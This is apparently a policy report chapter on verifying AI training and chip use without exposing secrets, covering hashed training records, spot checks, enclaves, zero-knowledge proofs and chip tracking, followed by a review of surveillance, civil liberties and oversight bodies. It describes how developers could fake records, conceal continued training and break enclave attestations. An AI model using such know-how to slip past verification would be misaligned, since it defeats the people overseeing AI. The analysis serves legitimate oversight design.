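Cloud companies meter their chips to bill customers, so they could report totals at almost no extra cost. A customer who kept 750 chips busy for a month would show up as about 550,000 chip-hours. To reveal even less, a company could report only the number of customers above a limit, and give a name only when a court ordered it to.

But a total doesn't show what the chips were doing. The same chips run climate models, and Shavit (2023) writes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that there is no straightforward way to tell such work from AI training. A customer could also split a large run among several cloud companies. To notice that, an agency would have to match accounts across the companies, which would require the names that the totals were supposed to hide.

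Shavit proposed a way to check the training itself using hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. If anyone changes the file, the hash changes, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. A developer that hands over the hash of a record has therefore committed to the record without showing it.

The record, or training transcript, contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. Training from the same checkpoint with the same data produces nearly the same next checkpoint, so an inspector can test one segment of the record by re-running only that segment.

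The inspector and the developer would do this on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both trust, with no outside connection. The developer would load the real files, and the cluster would check that they match the hashes and repeat the segment. The inspector would learn only whether the record passed.

Hashing the records is the easy part. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that automatically signs and hashes each training job, though so far it only handles models that work on images or tables of data.

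### A worked example

Suppose a law bars developers from training models on a certain collection of software exploits, and a developer plans a run of, say, 10^26 operations.

1. Before training, the developer divides the run into 10,000 equal segments and gives the inspector a hash of the settings and data for each.
2. During training, it saves a checkpoint at the end of every segment and sends the inspector the hash.
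3. Afterwards, the inspector picks 300 segments at random. The developer couldn't have known which ones to prepare.
4. The trusted cluster checks the files for those segments against the hashes, searches the data for exploits and repeats the training.
5. If a repeated segment doesn't end close to the checkpoint on record, the record fails.

Now suppose the developer used exploits in 100 of the segments and listed harmless data for them instead. The harmless data would lead to different weights, so any of those segments would fail. Each segment the inspector picks has a 99 percent chance of being honest:

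chance of missing every false segment = 0.99^300 ≈ 5%

Re-running 3 percent of the segments gives a 95 percent chance of catching the false record. At $2.50 per chip per hour, the whole run would cost about $174 million and the check about $5.2 million.

| False segments out of 10,000 | Segments to re-run for a 95% chance of catching one | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | $0.5 million |
| 100 | About 300 | $5.2 million |
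| 10 | About 2,600 | $45 million |

Sampling costs much less when many segments are false than when only a few are. With only 10 false segments, the $5.2 million check would catch the lie about a quarter of the time. That chance of being caught could still deter a company with a lot to lose, but not one that cares more about winning a race.

The 95 percent is also a best case, because it assumes that every false segment fails the test. Chips don't repeat long calculations exactly, so an inspector has to accept small differences, and researchers have built fake records that passed earlier versions of the test. Shavit wrote in 2023 that a provably secure method might be a long way off. Committing to the data beforehand makes faking harder, but he saw no obvious way to do this for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates much of its training data as it learns from its own attempts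 at tasks. The problem has become more serious since then, because frontier developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

A true record can also be incomplete. If a developer reported a run that ended at 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the limit, and then secretly kept training, every segment in its record would still pass.

To catch this, Shavit would have the chips' built-in software pause at random moments, hash the weights in memory and store the hash. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and ask the developer for a training record that accounted for each hash. A developer that had no such record, or had tampered with a chip, would have to explain why.

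He estimated what this would take worldwide, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100. To have a 90 percent chance of catching any run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. The number of inspectors would rise with the number of chips, and the estimate leaves out the cost of tracking every chip from the factory onwards. He excluded personal computers because policing them would be unacceptable.

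### Sealed hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

An inspector and a developer might not need a neutral cluster if the developer's own chips could run the inspection in a secure enclave. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that runs a program on data the machine's owner can't read or alter. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran. The inspector supplies the program, the developer supplies the data, and only the answer comes out.

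Nvidia has sold AI chips with such a mode since the H100. A 2024 benchmark found that it slowed most language-model queries by less than 7 percent, though the slowdown may differ for training across thousands of chips.

The main weakness of enclaves is that someone with physical access to a server can break their protection. TEE.fail, an attack university researchers published in October 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to steal secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and fake attestations for Nvidia chips. A developer has physical access to every server it owns, so enclaves protect its data from outsiders better than they protect an inspector from tampering by the developer.

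*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a cluster, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. It also mentions two other designs, tamper-proof enclosures and small chips that watch memory traffic. The fingerprints would give an inspector raw evidence of how somebody used the compute, but the inspector would still have to work out whether that use was allowed.

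A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a colour-blind friend holds a red ball and a green one and doubts that they differ. He puts them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, then shows them to you again and asks whether he did. If you were guessing, the chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still can't tell which is red.

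A developer could use much heavier mathematics to prove facts about a model while keeping it hidden. In the method from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to its weights and proves that they reach a stated result on a public text. If it substituted other weights, the proof would almost certainly fail. ZkAudit, an earlier system that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes, comes closer to what an inspector wants. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights, and auditors can later ask questions about either.

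Producing these proofs is very slow, however. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one step of light retraining on 2,048 tokens took about 17 seconds, or 31 in a more demanding setting, though a laptop could check the final proof for the whole job in less than a fifth of a second. At 17 seconds a step, a proof covering 10 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a frontier model, would take one such machine about 2,600 years. Many machines could share the work, but training a model from scratch would also require more work per step because it changes all the weights. The retraining in the study adjusted only a small set of added weights, which made the task roughly ten times lighter.

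Zero-knowledge proofs are slow even for tiny models. *Certified but Private* (2026) reports taking 45 seconds to prove a guarantee about a network that reads handwritten digits and has three layers of 20 units. Such proofs may suit narrow claims about small models fairly soon, but proving a full frontier training run is far out of reach at these speeds. Like a training record, a proof covers only the model that the developer discloses.

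### Summaries of what people ask

Overseers may also want to know how people use AI, in which case the data to keep hidden belongs to the public. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio that summarises conversations with its chatbot. An Anthropic model describes each conversation in a few words, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions, discards groups that are too small, and shows analysts only the topic and size of each remaining group. Anthropic put the cost at about $50 for 100,000 conversations.

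With such summaries, an inspector would see, for example, a rise in questions about computer viruses without reading anyone's messages. But the inspector would have to trust the company's model and how the company chose and grouped the conversations. Users would also have to trust the company, which still holds everything they wrote.

Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee by adding random noise to published totals, so that nobody can tell whether any one person's data is in them. If the noise typically shifts a count by about 10, a count of 40,000 people asking about a topic is still accurate, but a count of three people asking how to make nerve gas might be published as 15 or zero.

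That makes the method good for measuring trends but nearly useless for finding a rare criminal. Better mathematics won't fix this, because the method is designed to hide individuals. Officials who want to find three dangerous people must either look at individuals or watch for something else, such as orders for DNA.

Barez, Friend and colleagues describe further practical problems in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*. Strong noise makes results less accurate, which can discourage agencies from using it, and someone could still combine published totals with other data to learn about individuals. They also say that public-sector AI systems almost never come with such safeguards switched on.

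### The dispute over tracking chips

American politicians have been arguing about the much simpler question of where a chip is. Smugglers buy restricted chips through shell companies in places such as Malaysia and send them to China. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would make companies do more to detect this smuggling.

One method estimates a chip's location by measuring delay. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which returns an authenticated identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a chip in the same city could answer in one or two milliseconds, while the round trip to a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip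 seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. He could, however, try to steal the chip's secret key and answer from a computer in Malaysia.

The location check reveals very little. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

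Critics worry about what else a tracking system could do. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that hackers might exploit the mechanism. It also noted that the original bill required the Commerce Department to consider further mechanisms that could check what a chip was working on, slow it down or switch it off. Nvidia stated its position in a line its opponents like to quote: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

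Supporters reply that the bill only requires checking where chips are. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from an advocacy group that backs the bill, says it prohibits kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as *requiring* them. A company could still add one, and a later Congress could demand one. Supporters are right that a location check needs no back door, but critics reasonably worry about where a tracking law could lead.

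The bill has also become more flexible. A July 2025 draft filed with the House Rules Committee accepted regular on-site audits or certified inventories as alternatives to signals. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version required neither location tracking nor a remote off switch and let existing security practices count. The alternatives aren't necessarily less intrusive, since an auditor counting chips in a data centre sees much more than a signal reveals.

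By November the Senate had put the bill into its version of the annual defence act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. She writes that the bill would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Congress still has to pass the defence act, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law soon.

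Nvidia has meanwhile moved to track chips on its own, though an industry group it belongs to had called chip tracking untested and perhaps infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where their chips are. It gave no starting date. The software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

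This tool collects more than a location. It sends operating data from customers' servers to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains. The program on the server can only read data, and it is open source, so customers can check what it collects. Still, Nvidia, which warned against spyware, now plans to make its customers send it more information than the bill's supporters asked for.

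None of this shows who is using a chip. To comply with the November rule on remote access, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes, data centres will still have to ask their customers for that information.

### Does a small budget lead to cruder monitoring?

If the methods that reveal least cost the most, an agency short of money will tend to demand whole files. The costs fit this pattern for training records, but not for every kind of monitoring.

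Most of the $5.2 million for the check pays for verification, which would be needed even without privacy protections. An inspector who copied the entire record and read it on government computers would still have to re-run segments to test it, because a copied record can be as false as a hashed one. Privacy adds the cost of a neutral cluster. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need about three months for the check and, at $40,000 a chip, would cost $40 million before the building and electricity. If several developers' audits kept it busy all year, it might cost no more than renting. CAISI can rent chips for a single check with its $10 million a year, but it would need a larger budget, such as $100 million a year, to buy the cluster.

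A small agency might also skip the re-running and judge the record by reading staff messages and interviewing engineers. This is cheaper but much more intrusive, and for training records it is probably the most likely result of a tight budget.

For location checks, however, the less intrusive method is also cheaper, at least for the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security has too few people to follow smuggled chips from port to port, and a location signal costs far less than sending an inspector to Malaysia. Customers bear some of the burden. A manager at an American server company with a base in Malaysia told Martin that honest buyers there already face a time-consuming extra layer of checks under the new export rules.

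Cost is hardly an obstacle to monitoring chatbot conversations. A model can summarize 100,000 of them for $50, while a person who spent a minute on each would need almost 1,700 hours. But a model could also search the same conversations for suspicious individuals at a similar price, so tight budgets no longer protect people from having officials read all their messages.

Zero-knowledge proofs are expensive for the developer and almost free for the inspector, so a poorly funded agency will have good reason to demand them if they ever become practical for large models. It will also have good reason to demand spot checks if the law makes developers pay for them. Shavit thought developers would accept an extra cost of 1 percent of their training compute much more readily than 20 percent. The $5.2 million check comes to 3 percent, not counting the cost of the cluster.

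Developers can't easily pay for methods that don't exist yet, though. Somebody has to fund the research on fake records and build the first neutral cluster before an inspector needs either. Chips sold without the logging features may never get them. An agency that has to act after an accident will use whatever methods are ready, and in 2026 it would mostly have to ask for the files.

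## How should oversight and liberty be weighed, and who checks the monitors?

An inspector who asks for a developer's files will usually see more than the inspection needs. Before granting the power to inspect, a legislature has to judge whether the extra safety is worth the loss of privacy and the risk that officials will misuse what they learn. Most of the theory on this comes from arguments over terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

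### Can safety and liberty go on the same scale?

Richard Posner, an American judge who applied economics to law, thought oversight and liberty could be weighed against each other. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he argued that governments neglect very unlikely but enormous disasters, and that cost-benefit analysis is the best remedy. When nobody knows how likely a disaster is, he suggested working backwards from government spending. If a government spends $10 million a year to prevent a loss of $1 trillion, it is acting as if the money removed a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. Experts can then say whether that risk looks too low.

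In *Not a Suicide Pact* (2006), Posner said that judges would ideally narrow a right until narrowing it further would reduce liberty more than it improved safety. But liberty and safety have no common unit of measurement, so in practice a judge would have to guess where that point is.

Sagar (2009) explains in *Who Holds the Balance?* that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wants officials to use cost-benefit analysis because it restrains panic. Sunstein thinks frightened people picture the worst case vividly and forget how unlikely it is, so they accept restrictions they don't need. This reasoning may appeal to civil libertarians. He also wants courts to insist that the legislature formally approve any measure that restricts liberty.

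Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that a government that already uses its powers sensibly can't increase either security or liberty without reducing the other. They say that people should accept less liberty in an emergency, and that judges should let the executive decide how much less, because judges know less about the threat and act more slowly.

How to weigh oversight against liberty depends largely on whether the government uses its powers sensibly. If a programme takes away privacy and catches nobody, ending it does not reduce security.

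Jeremy Waldron raised this doubt in *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003). He thinks much of the public pressure for restrictions is symbolic, because people want to see the government do something dramatic, whether or not it makes them safer. He also objects to the word "we" in "we must give up some liberty for our security", because after 2001 most Americans gained whatever security there was, while Muslims and immigrants lost most of the liberty. Waldron accepts that governments may sometimes restrict liberties, but he wants specific rules about which restrictions are allowed and when.

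His question about whose liberty is at stake is useful for judging AI oversight. When a government inspects a frontier developer, the company loses some secrecy and everyone gains some protection. If software searched chatbot conversations for signs of a weapons plot, it would probably flag biology students far more often than anyone else, and they would lose their privacy to protect people who are never investigated.

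Others reject weighing altogether. Nozick's limits on what anyone may do to a person are one version of this view. Ronald Dworkin called rights "trumps", meaning that a benefit to the majority isn't a good enough reason to override them. But according to Sagar, Richard Tuck argues that when two rights conflict, people have to rank them, and they put the right to life first. Privacy may then get less protection than it would under a utilitarian theory, which can treat safety as one interest among several.

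Tamar Meisels comes close to confirming Tuck's fear. In *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* she agrees with Waldron that balance is a poor metaphor, but she argues that there is no balance to strike, because people form a state for the sake of security and nobody can enjoy liberty without personal safety. Applied carelessly to human extinction, this reasoning would justify almost any surveillance. John Locke answered this kind of argument in 1689 when he said it would be foolish to escape polecats and foxes by letting lions eat you, meaning that people also need safety from their own government.

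Benjamin Wittes noticed in Brookings' *Against a Crude Balance* that people who reject the image of a balance tend to come back to it. This is hard to avoid because a legislature has to make a decision. A reasonable compromise is to forbid a few uses of AI oversight outright, such as tracking political opponents, and weigh the benefits and drawbacks of the rest.

### An illustration with two programmes

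A monitoring programme breaks even when:

fall in the chance of disaster × loss from disaster = money spent + added chance of abuse × harm from abuse

It is worth having if the left side is larger. Unlike Jones's model, this formula counts the harm that officials might do.

These numbers are invented to show how the formula works. Suppose the disaster would kill 100,000 Americans, a loss of $1 trillion at $10 million a life. One programme inspects a dozen developers, and the other searches everything anyone in the country types into an AI system.

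| | Inspecting a dozen developers | Monitoring everyone's AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent per year | $100 million | $3.4 billion ($10 a person) |
| Fall in the yearly chance of disaster | 0.1 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Expected loss averted | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Added yearly chance of serious abuse | 1% | 1% |
| Harm if the abuse happens | $10 billion | $3.4 trillion ($10,000 a person) |
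| Expected harm from abuse | $100 million | $34 billion |
| Net result | Gain of $800 million | Loss of $27.4 billion |

An official could abuse the first programme by leaking a company's secrets or by blocking its model to punish it. A government could abuse the second by using people's private messages against its critics. The second programme prevents ten times as much harm and is no more likely to be abused, but its expected harm far outweighs its benefit because abuse would hurt so many people. It would break even only if the added chance of abuse were below about 1 in 500 a year. The first programme's inspections would break even if they were only a fifth as effective as the table assumes.

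The formula also leaves out what people lose by being watched, even if officials never misuse what they learn. If each of 340 million people would pay $20 a year for privacy, that loss would be $6.8 billion a year, and the broad programme would fail even with no abuse.

But assuming a bigger disaster reverses the result. If the danger were the death of every American, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion, and the broad programme would avert an expected $340 billion of it by lowering the yearly risk by 0.01 percentage points. To reject the programme, you would have to put the harm from abuse at about $99,000 a person instead of $10,000. That figure isn't absurd for a lasting tyranny, but a calculation like this does little to protect liberty once somebody enters a large enough disaster. The case for the narrow programme depends much less on such guesses.

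### What did American surveillance find?

The United States has tried one kind of mass monitoring. Under secret court orders, large phone companies gave the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of their customers' calls. The records included phone numbers and the times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. The public learned of this in 2013 only because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked it.

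An analyst who searched for one suspicious number could see the records of everyone in contact with it, then of their contacts, and then of one more circle of contacts. If each person had 75 new contacts, a single search would take in:

75 × 75 × 75 ≈ 420,000 people

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, examined the programme's results in January 2014. It found no case where the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. Officials replied that the programme also gave them peace of mind when it showed that a foreign plot had no American link. The board's majority didn't think this justified collecting everybody's records and recommended ending the programme, though two members dissented.

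In 2015 Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one, in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA asked for those connected to approved targets. The NSA still collected about 434 million records in 2018, under orders that covered 11 targets. The board's 2020 report, published after the NSA had shut the new programme down, found that it had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two of these contained information the FBI didn't already have, and one of the two led to a new investigation.

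These programmes are strong evidence against the idea that a loss of liberty always brings some security, but they don't show that surveillance never works. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of chosen foreigners abroad without a warrant, and the same board judged it valuable in a separate 2014 report. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that Section 702 has helped the United States stop terrorist attacks and track cyber threats. Section 702, which starts with particular targets, did better than the programme that collected everybody's records.

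### How the purpose changes

Function creep means using a monitoring power for purposes other than the one that justified it. The FBI's COINTELPRO, the best-known American case, began in 1956 as a secret effort to disrupt the Communist Party. By the time burglars stole the files that exposed it in 1971, the FBI had extended it to the Ku Klux Klan, civil rights organisations and student opponents of the Vietnam War. In 1964, as part of a wider campaign against Martin Luther King, the bureau sent him an anonymous letter that appeared to urge him to kill himself. A Senate committee later counted more than 2,000 COINTELPRO actions.

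The use of Section 702 has also spread beyond its original purpose, though less far. Agencies collect foreigners' messages, including those exchanged with Americans, and the FBI can search them for an American's name. Nextgov reports that the FBI has admitted improperly searching for people involved in the January 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested at racial justice protests in 2020. Civil-liberties groups say officials also searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

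An AI testing body could be tempted to keep software flaws secret. Its evaluators measure how well models find these flaws, and spies would like to know about them before anyone repairs them. Guariglia (2026), an analyst at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), told a House subcommittee that the NSA had kept such flaws secret for its own use, and that hostile states and other attackers then found and exploited them. He thinks AI strengthens the case for disclosure because somebody else will soon discover the same flaw. A law could require CAISI to report every flaw it finds to the software's maker, since keeping flaws secret might leave computers insecure.

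### Rules for handling the records

The improper Section 702 searches violated existing limits, so a rule restricting what information can be used for needs someone to enforce it. Such a rule works better when officials who might use the information for other purposes never receive it, as when Congress kept environmental officials out of chemical weapons inspections.

Deletion rules protect people from a later government that ignores the limits. The NSA had to delete its phone records after five years, and in 2014 the review board suggested reducing that to three. But AI overseers sometimes need old records. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find its agent's breach of the Medicare portal, so a rule requiring logs to be deleted after 30 days could have destroyed the evidence. It would make sense to keep records of what a company's own agents did for a year or more, and to delete users' conversations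 much sooner.

A warrant requirement makes an official convince a judge before searching. In 2024 a 212–212 tie in the House of Representatives defeated a proposal to make the FBI get a warrant before searching Section 702 data for information about Americans. A bill that the House passed in April 2026 would instead have FBI attorneys approve these searches and the intelligence director's office review them every month, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* These reviews may catch careless mistakes, but both the attorneys and the reviewers work for the president. Judges aren't a complete safeguard either. The secret court that oversees foreign intelligence approved the bulk collection of phone records more than 30 times after hearing only from the government.

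### Can the public trust the numbers?

The government publishes how often the FBI searches Section 702 data for information about Americans. Nextgov reports more than 57,000 searches in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The drop of about 90 percent from 2023 to 2024 appears to show that reforms worked.

The reported number of searches may partly reflect a change in what got counted. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that the secret court criticised agencies for using filter tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search. Those uses were left out of the audits and the annual count. The FBI's director has boasted that its searches are over 99 percent compliant. The article argues against renewing the law. The court's ruling is still secret, so outsiders can't tell how many searches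 are missing.

Sagar thinks secrecy of this kind undermines most other safeguards. Anyone can have an opinion about how much liberty a threat justifies giving up, but the executive decides which facts about the threat to release. People who suspect it of exaggerating have to ask the same officials for the secret evidence they need to check. Sagar concludes that the public often learns only afterwards whether the sacrifice was worth it.

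Outsiders can check part of AI oversight, because much of its evidence needn't come from spying. CAISI could publish most of its test scores and methods, and other laboratories could repeat the tests. It would still have to keep some findings secret, such as exactly how a model helped with a pathogen. Guariglia warns that when governments buy AI from companies, official secrecy and trade secrecy together prevent both auditors and the people affected from seeing how a system reached its conclusion.

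### When a power expires

Section 702 shows how an expiry date works in practice. In June 2026 President Trump named Bill Pulte acting director of national intelligence. Pulte was a housing official known for using mortgage documents to accuse Trump's opponents of fraud. In response, Democrats blocked the law's renewal, and it lapsed on 12 June. McDaniel (2026), in *Trump nominates Jay Clayton to serve as director of national intelligence*, called the lapse a huge deal symbolically but probably not practically.

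He was right about the practical effect. Existing court orders let agencies keep collecting until 17 March 2027, and Banner and Backbone reports that Clayton, who now holds the post, told Congress the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection. The deadline gave legislators a way to protest an appointment, but they could have won a stronger concession if the surveillance had stopped.

Legislators can also avoid a real debate by attaching a renewal to a must-pass bill. Banner and Backbone reports that Senator Mark Warner thinks Congress can't renew Section 702 in 2026 unless the renewal is part of a larger bill. More than two dozen groups have asked congressional leaders not to put the renewal in the defence act, where members couldn't vote separately on a warrant requirement.

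In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter expiry rule for emergency powers. They would lapse every two months unless the legislature renewed them, first by a 60 percent majority, then 70, then 80. He also wanted the government to compensate innocent people it had detained. The rising threshold would make a permanent emergency very difficult, but the danger from AI may last longer than a few months, and just over a fifth of the legislature could eventually end a power that most people still needed.

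Expiry dates suit some kinds of AI oversight better than others. Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, CAISI's authority would lapse after three years, which would threaten routine model testing that doesn't intrude on anyone's private life. The case for an early expiry date is much stronger for a power to demand chatbot conversations, with a separate vote required to renew it and no extension through existing orders.

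### The board that lost its members

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board produced the best public evidence on the phone programmes because its members could read classified files. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, and by April 2026 the board had one member, Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in his first administration.

The board needs three members to do official business, and Travis LeBlanc, one of the fired members, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that it can't act at the board level without them. Its staff still issued a report on Section 702 that April, which found that recent reforms had improved compliance and warned that too few searches for information about Americans could leave threats undetected. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union said the report "should not be taken seriously". The staff's warning could still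 be correct, but readers can't know what a full board would have asked the staff to investigate.

Departures can weaken such a board, as can removals by the president. The board also lost its quorum when members left early in 2017, and The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) describes how members rushed to finish several classified reports before leaving. A law could let members stay until their successors arrive, and let those who remain keep investigating without a quorum.

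LeBlanc and another fired member, Edward Felten, sued. A district judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The Supreme Court made their case harder on 29 June 2026, when it held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason such as neglect of duty. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the people. Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the ruling "grievously wrong", as TPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports.

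National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) explains that, after the ruling, Congress may still be able to protect an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". The privacy board might qualify, since it investigates and advises but can't punish anyone. Mathur-Ashton's *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (2026) reports on an appeal hearing on 17 November, where the fired members' lawyer argued that Congress had shown it wanted an independent board when it moved the board out of the president's executive office. James's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) notes that the case could affect other agencies.

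The president could almost certainly fire the members of an American AI commission that had the power to fine OpenAI. Congress could have a separate body watch the commission, and that body would have a better chance of staying independent if it had no power to punish. The Government Accountability Office would be safer still, because it belongs to Congress and the president can't remove its head. It would need a clear right to see the commission's files and enough staff who understand AI.

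Bogen (2024), of the Center for Democracy & Technology, wanted the privacy board to check whether intelligence agencies were letting AI choose whom to surveil. She thought the board was the only independent agency that could do this, and that without it the agencies would "grade their own homework". The loss of its members has therefore weakened oversight of the government's AI just as its use is growing.

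### A yearly vote or secure money?

Congress can stop a programme by refusing to fund it in a yearly vote, but only if legislators know about the programme. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency began developing Total Information Awareness, a set of tools to search travel, financial, medical and other records for signs of terrorist plots. After an outcry, Congress first restricted the project in 2003 and then cut off its funding. The cut closed the office and ended the plan as the public knew it, but a classified part of the law preserved some of the tools for use on foreigners, and journalists reported in 2006 that pieces of the project had moved to the NSA. COINTELPRO ran for 15 years on money that Congress supplied without knowing what it paid for.

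Legislators can weaken an overseer by cutting its budget. A company that dislikes an AI inspector only has to persuade a few of the legislators who control the inspector's funding, and they don't have to explain the cut publicly.

Congress tried to prevent this when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. The bureau supervises lenders and draws its money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, up to a legal cap. Lenders argued that this violated the Constitution's rule that public money needs an appropriation. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2 in May 2024. It held that an appropriation is a law that specifies a source of money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it, so Congress doesn't have to vote on the funding every year.

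Congress could therefore give CAISI or an AI inspectorate a standing source of income, such as a levy on developers. But secure funding protects an agency only while its leaders want to use it. The Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's staff in 2025, and that July Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding by nearly half. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* reports on a later plan to lay off about half of the remaining workers. An appeals court declined to approve the plan immediately and sent the dispute back to a district judge.

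Separating oversight funding by purpose is probably the best arrangement. Model testing and safety audits could have secure funding, since the main risk is that companies will get them cut. Any programme that collects information about identifiable people should have to win a public vote every year, with its cost on a separate line. An agency that wanted to move from testing models to watching users would then have to ask for the money openly.

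### What do civil-liberties groups want?

In 2026 the main American civil-liberties groups worried more about how governments use AI than about how little they inspect it. Guariglia told the subcommittee that EFF opposes using generative AI for mass surveillance. He said the Pentagon had pressed Anthropic to make its technology available for all purposes, including surveillance of Americans. In his view, Congress has to step in when the military wants to override limits that companies insist on.

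His main argument is that privacy used to depend partly on the police being unable to follow everybody, because following even one person took a lot of work. AI can now combine someone's web visits, posts and phone locations and infer, for example, which mosque they attend. The groups that oppose a quick renewal of Section 702 make the same point in their letter. They want a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages and a ban on buying data that the government would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed such a ban by 219 votes to 199 in 2024, but it did not become law.

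Guariglia also suggests ways to spend public money on security without watching anyone. The government could update its own systems promptly and replace old software with programs written in safer languages. He cites an estimate that at least 65 percent of software vulnerabilities come from one type of memory error that those languages prevent. These measures would help against AI-assisted hacking, but not against an engineered virus or a model that escapes its developer's control.

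Little of this conflicts with paying CAISI to test models. An evaluator could still examine OpenAI's safeguards under a rule requiring warrants for Americans' messages. Civil liberties groups would have much more reason to fight a law that made cloud companies report on their customers or let inspectors read chatbot conversations. Legislators have good reason to listen to them, since EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union were warning about Section 702 long before the FBI admitted misusing it.

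### Would the public accept the trade?

Polls show wide support for AI safety rules, but pollsters seldom ask whether people would give up money or privacy for them. In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed.

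The poll's wording makes the result hard to apply here. The only drawback it mentions is slower development, which many people wouldn't mind. It also combines safety with data security, so someone who fears a rogue model and someone who fears government snooping would give the same answer. A better poll would ask whether people would pay a stated amount in tax for model testing, and separately whether they would let inspectors read chatbot conversations.

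Surveys about phone and internet surveillance suggest that people's views on weighing AI oversight against liberty would depend heavily on the question asked. In June 2013, just after Snowden's leak, the Pew Research Center and the *Washington Post* found that 62 percent of Americans thought investigating terrorist threats mattered more than avoiding intrusions on privacy. But in the same survey, 45 percent would let the government monitor everyone's email and other online activity to prevent attacks, and 52 percent would not.

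A month later, Pew tested the effect of wording directly by giving people different descriptions of the government's data collection. Support was 37 percent when the description mentioned that courts had approved it and 25 percent when it didn't. Mentioning terrorism raised support from 26 to 35 percent. A pollster could probably shift support for AI monitoring just as easily by mentioning a judge or a pandemic. Legislators can therefore learn very little from a large majority for "AI oversight" about whether people would let an inspector read their messages.
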